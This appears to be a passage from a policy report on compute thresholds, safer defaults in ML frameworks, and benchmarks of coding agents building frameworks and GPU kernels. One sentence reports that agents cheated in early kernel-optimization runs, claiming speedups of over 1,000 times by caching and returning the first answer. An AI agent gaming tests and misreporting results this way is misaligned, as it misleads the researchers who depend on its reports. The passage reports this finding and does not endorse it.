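| Years from now | Operations for the same quality | Chips for a 116-day run |
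|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^24 | 510 |
| 5 | 7 × 10^23 | 70 |

The estimated time for the compute requirement to halve is uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 13 months. After three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 7 at the slowest rate and about 110 at the fastest. Either way, a project that once needed a large data center would become much easier to hide.

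Fixed thresholds can already miss very capable models. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, as does the Chinese draft, but Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to watch more and more universities and small companies, which Sastry and colleagues want to avoid. China's draft adds the parameter count and the rankings as alternatives, but a laboratory can design a model just under the threshold of 2 trillion parameters, and ranking organizations often disagree.

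Chip controls can still gain time, since the companies with the most compute will probably reach a dangerous capability before smaller groups can afford it. Kembery himself cautions that small models may stop improving so quickly. He recommends governing algorithms and data as well as compute. Such governance could protect methods that laboratories still keep secret, but it can't make a method secret again once it is in a public software library.

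### Safer defaults

Framework developers can also encourage good practice instead of restricting access. Many people never change a program's default settings, so a safe default can protect users who would never read a warning. Since version 2.6, for example, PyTorch has opened model files in a restricted mode by default, whereas in earlier versions users had to turn that mode on. Users can still turn it off, and some library developers have done so.

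PyTorch also includes a test that compares the slopes from automatic differentiation with estimates made by trial, as in the first worked example. A programmer who makes a mistake in a new layer's slope formula can catch it this way before wasting a long training run.

Record keeping mostly happens in libraries built on top of the frameworks. Hugging Face's Transformers can draft a model card, a short description of a trained model, with the settings and test results filled in. Google has published add-ons for TensorFlow that compare a model's errors across groups of people and help protect the privacy of people whose data was used in training. These tools are all optional, and none of the three main frameworks checks a model for dangerous abilities.

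A framework would be a poor place to check how a model will be used, because it has no information about the model's purpose. PyTorch does have a tool that counts a model's operations, which a company could use to estimate whether a training run will cross a legal threshold. But someone who wants to avoid the law can leave the counter off or delete it, so features like these help developers who already want to comply.

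### Frameworks written by agents

Withholding a tool achieves less if AI agents can write a replacement. The most direct test is VibeTensor, a small framework that coding agents wrote in about two months for Nvidia researchers (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set the goals but did not check the changes line by line. The agents ran the tests themselves and kept the changes that passed.

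The result has its own automatic differentiation and its own management of GPU memory, and its core runs to about 63,500 lines of code. It successfully trained three small models, but much more slowly than PyTorch on the same Nvidia H100 chip:

| Training task | PyTorch | VibeTensor | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing sequences | 4.0 ms per step | 12.0 ms per step | 3.0 times |
| Classifying small images | 6.5 s per pass through the data | 37.7 s per pass through the data | 5.8 times |
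| Small language model trained on Shakespeare | 13.9 ms per step | 80.6 ms per step | 5.8 times |

Much of the trouble came from how the parts fitted together. Some of the kernels the agents wrote were faster than PyTorch's, including one for attention that was 1.5 times as fast on a typical training task. But the agents had also added a safety lock that stopped the program from running two backward passes at once, and Xu and colleagues explain how such a lock can leave fast kernels idle. The program also reused GPU memory without clearing it first, a mistake that appeared only after many training steps, so a single-step test would have missed it.

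Xu and colleagues advise against using VibeTensor in real products. The agents also checked many of their results against PyTorch's, which they could not have done in a world without free frameworks.

Agents have improved since then. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write three kernels for recent language models, starting from simple PyTorch versions. People steered the agents but did not write, edit or review the kernel code. In a kernel-writing contest's official evaluation, one of the kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an established kernel library. The agents sometimes cheated, and in some early runs they reported speedups of more than 1,000 times by saving the first answer and returning it again. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), agents wrote two more GPU kernels without a person editing the code.

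Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, gave 11 agents larger jobs, each with a time limit of 4 to 12 hours and no internet access. They compared the results with leading human-built systems on the same chips:

| Task | Human-built system for comparison | Agents that beat it, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | Megatron-LM with a published recipe | 4 |
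| Prepare a model for reinforcement learning | Megatron-LM with a published data mixture | 3 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | Miles | 0 (three came close) |
| Build an engine to run a large model | SGLang | 2 |
| Build the program around a coding agent | Claude Code | 1 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models | Nvidia's Dynamo | 2 |

The engine task is the most relevant to frameworks. The agents were given PyTorch, Hugging Face's Transformers and a basic server, and had to run a 320-billion-parameter model for simulated customers. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 built an engine that earned $11.52 per GPU-hour, 41% more than the $8.18 earned by SGLang, an open-source engine. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol earned $9.70. Using Opus cost about $140, not counting the chips. Six of the 11 agents scored zero.

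The winning engines had to run only one model, whereas SGLang supports many. The agents couldn't look anything up during the test, but they had probably learned from the public code of programs like SGLang in training, so decades of published software likely contributed to the results.

Agents do worse when they have to change a large existing program. Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfraDev*, asked six agents to reproduce 36 real improvements to Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl. The average improvement had changed about 1,800 lines in 17 files. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Sol, completed 38.9% of the tasks. Agents most often failed because their code didn't fit the rest of the program. The tests they wrote rarely checked whether a change saved the memory or time it was supposed to. The projects' own tests passed 102 of the 216 attempts, but only 69 of those passed stricter checks.

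Deng and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, so their results differ from Singularity-Bench's partly because the models differ. *TensorBench* (2026) reports success rates from 22.1% to 64.8% for seven agents on another set of framework tasks. Maintaining PyTorch for millions of users is harder than writing a program that does one job, but a group that wants to train or run one model needs only such a program.

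### Would withholding a tool still work?

Withholding a tool delays other people only until somebody rebuilds it. In the earlier example, a group with $1 million had to wait 2.6 years before it could afford to train a dangerous model, and a tool that used chips twice as efficiently cut the wait by 4.6 months. If the tool's owner kept it private and agents could rebuild it in two months, the group could have them rebuild it during the wait, losing no time and paying only for the agents.

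Restricting access to frameworks would hurt people with weaker agents more. On Singularity-Bench's index, where 1 means matching the human-built systems on average, agents using closed models averaged 1.01 and agents using open-weight models averaged 0.53. No agent using an open-weight model built an engine as good as SGLang. Withholding a tool like SGLang would therefore slow down a group that had only open-weight models, at least until those models improved.

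Unlike developers of open-source frameworks, companies that sell access to closed models can turn customers away. But a request for faster matrix multiplication code looks the same whether the customer wants to study proteins or build a weapon. A company that refused all such requests would lose many legitimate customers. To judge requests individually, it would need to know who its customers were and what they planned to train.
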